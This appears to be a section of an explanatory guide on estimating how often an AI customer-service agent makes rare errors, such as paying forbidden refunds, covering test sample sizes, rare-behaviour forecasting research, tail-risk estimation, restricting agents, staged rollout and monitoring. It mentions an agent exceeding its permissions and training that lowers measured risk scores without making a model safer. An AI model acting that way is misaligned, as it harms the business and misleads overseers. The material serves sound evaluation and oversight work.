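Official guidance supports a similar approach. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) recommends evaluating agents with different tools, models and levels of autonomy, with and without other agents, and at different times. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, released the guidance on 1 May jointly with agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance's advice on evaluation doesn't include sample sizes or acceptable failure rates, and it says current methods only partly capture real conditions.

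In January, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) announced a guide for companies, and NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) invited comments on how to secure agents.

### How many runs

Suppose the shop runs n independent tests and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

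p ≈ 3/n

After 10,000 runs without a forbidden refund, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, which is the upper limit at 95% confidence. The same calculation shows how many runs it takes to see a rare failure.

| Failure rate | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing one | Chance of seeing one in 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | Over 99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 63% |
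| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 10% |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 0.1% |

Measuring a failure rate takes more runs than seeing one failure. To estimate the rate to within about 20% of its true value, the shop needs to observe roughly 100 failures. If the rate is 0.1%, that takes about 100,000 runs.

Repeated runs of the same case are not independent. Suppose the shop replays 100 customer messages 100 times each, and results for the same message have a correlation of 0.2. By the earlier formula for correlated answers, the 10,000 runs are equivalent to about 480 independent ones. If no run fails, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.6%, rather than the 0.03% that 10,000 independent runs would give. The shop could estimate its overall rate more precisely by using more messages and repeating each one fewer times.

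The shop needs far fewer test conversations if it focuses on cases where failures are possible. Only customers with late returns can receive a forbidden refund, and they make up 5% of all customers. If the shop tests 10,000 conversations with these customers, it learns as much about forbidden refunds as it would from 200,000 ordinary conversations. It can multiply the failure rate in these tests by 5% to get the overall rate. It should still test some ordinary conversations, because testing only late returns can't reveal problems elsewhere.

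### Forecasting failures that no test has shown

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to forecast failures too rare to appear in a test. They measure how close each input comes to causing a failure, and extrapolate from the closest ones. The method has five steps:

1. Collect a sample of the queries that users are likely to send.
2. For each query, estimate its elicitation probability p, the chance that a single reply shows the behaviour. The tester can run the query many times, or compute the probability of one specific reply directly from the model.
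3. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p).
4. Take the ten highest scores and, for each, find the share S of queries that score at least as high. Fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b.
5. Extend the line to S = 1/n, where n is the number of queries expected in deployment, and convert the score back with p = e^(−e^(−ψ)).

Suppose the shop tests 1,000 messages about late returns. It finds that one in 100 gets a refund at least 1% of the time, and one in 1,000 at least 4% of the time. Their scores are −1.53 and −1.17, so the score rises by 0.36 for each tenfold increase in rarity. Two more such steps give a score of −0.45 for one message in 100,000, which corresponds to a probability of 21%. If the shop receives 100,000 such messages, it should therefore expect the most effective one to get a refund about a fifth of the time, and the customer who wrote it could post the wording online.

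Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of 10 in 72% of cases, and in 86% of cases for misuse forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a normal curve to all the scores.

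If the estimate is off by a factor of 10, the shop's 21% could really be 2%. The average error on the logarithmic scale was larger still, a factor of about 50, although it mostly concerned tiny probabilities. The method may not save much computing either. Unless the shop can read probabilities directly from the model, it needs 100,000 runs to test 1,000 messages 100 times each.

The forecast also assumes that test queries and real ones come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues studied only increases of up to 1,000 times in the number of queries. A line fitted to chat conversations doesn't forecast how the model will behave once it has a refund tool.

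Even if the distribution doesn't change, the sample can miss rare but important inputs. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic to forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all 11 models. They explain that the method can fail badly when the riskiest inputs are of a kind too rare to appear in the sample. If one late customer in 5,000 uses a wording copied from a forum, a sample of 1,000 messages will miss that wording about 82% of the time, but 100,000 real messages will contain about 20 examples. The scores of the other messages may not reveal the risk.

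Schwarzer and Niekum suggest training the model so that its highest scores follow a straight line. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. They trained models of up to 8 billion parameters. They warn that such training could lower a model's risk scores without making it safer.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate how often a model gives rare harmful replies, which needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeatedly sampling the original model. The researchers alter the internal activity of a copy of the model so that it gives harmful replies more often, then weight each harmful reply by how much less likely the original was to write it. If the copy gives a harmful reply 10% of the time, and the original is 1,000 times less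 likely to write each of those replies, the original's rate is 0.01%. The method requires access to the model's internals. The study also found that harmless rewording could change a query's risk by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording may not hold for another.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) describe a method that needs only a model's replies in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. They generate random prompts, keep those with the worst results, make variations of them and repeat. Keeping the worst tenth three times leaves prompts that represent about one in 1,000 of the original distribution. With as few as 200 runs, they estimated how often models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced extremely long answers. But the prompts come from random numbers and another model's vocabulary, and the researchers say their results are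 "not … estimates of deployment prevalence". *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) also concentrates its tests on inputs likely to cause failure and measures error rates of 0.1% to 0.01% with a relative standard error of about 1%.

These methods reduce the number of runs, but the shop still needs to know what its customers will send.

### When to restrict the agent instead

Forecasting makes sense when the shop can accept the failures that testing has not ruled out. After 10,000 test runs with no forbidden refund, the upper limit of 3 in 10,000 allows up to 300 forbidden refunds a year if the shop has a million conversations. At $40 each, they would cost up to $12,000, which the shop may accept. If the failure were sending the customer database to a stranger, the same test result would be almost worthless, and the shop should instead remove the agent's access to the full database.

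Restricting the agent is also better when someone will deliberately look for the failure, because a failure rate measured on ordinary customers is a poor guide to how often an attacker will cause it. Where software can apply a rule exactly, as it can with the refund deadline, there is little reason to forecast how often the model will follow it.

A cap is useful when the shop can't forbid an action altogether. If the payment system limits refunds to $2,000 a day, the shop can't lose more than that per day through the agent's refunds, however bad the forecast was. The shop still has to test that the cap works.

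Restricting an agent makes it less useful. The Gradient Institute describes risk assessors who won't approve an agent when nobody can list everything it might do. Companies usually respond by narrowing what the agent can do, which leaves mostly procedural tasks. The institute suggests two alternatives, without claiming that either is ready. The agent could submit its plans for approval, or the company could trust it gradually, as it would an apprentice.

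The Australian Signals Directorate recommends that humans approve high-impact actions, and that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions need approval. It also advises that, until testing methods mature, organisations should assume agents may behave unexpectedly and put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

### Releasing in stages

The same guidance recommends giving an agent more access and autonomy step by step, and evaluating it continuously to decide when to expand or reverse them. Suppose the shop has repaired its pair of agents and now forecasts 20 forbidden refunds per 10,000 conversations. The table shows when it would pause at each stage.

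| Stage | Conversations | Expected wrong refunds | Pause at | Chance of a pause if the forecast is right | Chance of a pause if the true rate is double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee approves every refund | 1,000 | 2 | 6 | 2% | 21% |
| Agent pays, with a low daily cap | 10,000 | 20 | 30 | 2% | 96% |
| Agent handles most customers | 100,000 | 200 | 230 | 2% | Over 99% |

The small stage is likely to catch only large forecast errors. It would catch a rate four times the forecast 81% of the time, but a rate twice the forecast only about 20% of the time. Its main value is that employees can stop wrong refunds before any money moves. The shop should count all the refunds the agent tried to pay, including those that employees stopped, because employees will no longer correct them at the next stage.

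These chances assume one count at the end of each stage. If the shop checks every day and pauses whenever the rate looks high, false alarms will be more common. A pause also doesn't prove that anything drastic has happened. In the simulations of ChatGPT, the median error was a factor of about 1.5. If the shop's true rate is 1.5 times its forecast, it will pause at the 10,000-conversation stage about half the time.

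The shop should choose the customers for each stage at random. If it starts with loyal customers or simple enquiries, the early results will look better than later ones. Even a random sample won't show how customers will adapt to the agent, because few of them will have learned what it can do.

When the shop compares the results with its forecast, it should use the same grader and check whether a forecast of "no change" would have done better. After several releases, it can use its record to adjust its ranges. If only six of the last ten outcomes fell within ranges it called 95% certain, the next range should be wider.

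### When a forecast no longer applies

Some changes alter only the numbers in a forecast, while others remove the evidence behind it.

| Change | Effect on the forecast | What the shop should do |
|---|---|---|
| Late returns rise from 5% to 10% of conversations | The overall rate doubles if the agent behaves as before | Recalculate from the rate for late returns |
| New model | Void | Repeat the tests |
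| Edited instructions, or policies in a new order | Void for the behaviours they affect | Retest those cases |
| New tool or wider permissions | Void | Test the change alone and with the existing tools |
| Customers begin to send agents | Void for those conversations | Test against persistent imitations and limit repeated requests |
| New grader | Nobody can check the forecast fairly | Regrade the old test replies with the new grader |

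The company that supplies the model may update it, or the courier may change its website, without the shop knowing. To detect such changes, the shop can run the same 1,000 test cases every week and investigate any shift in the results that is too large to be chance.
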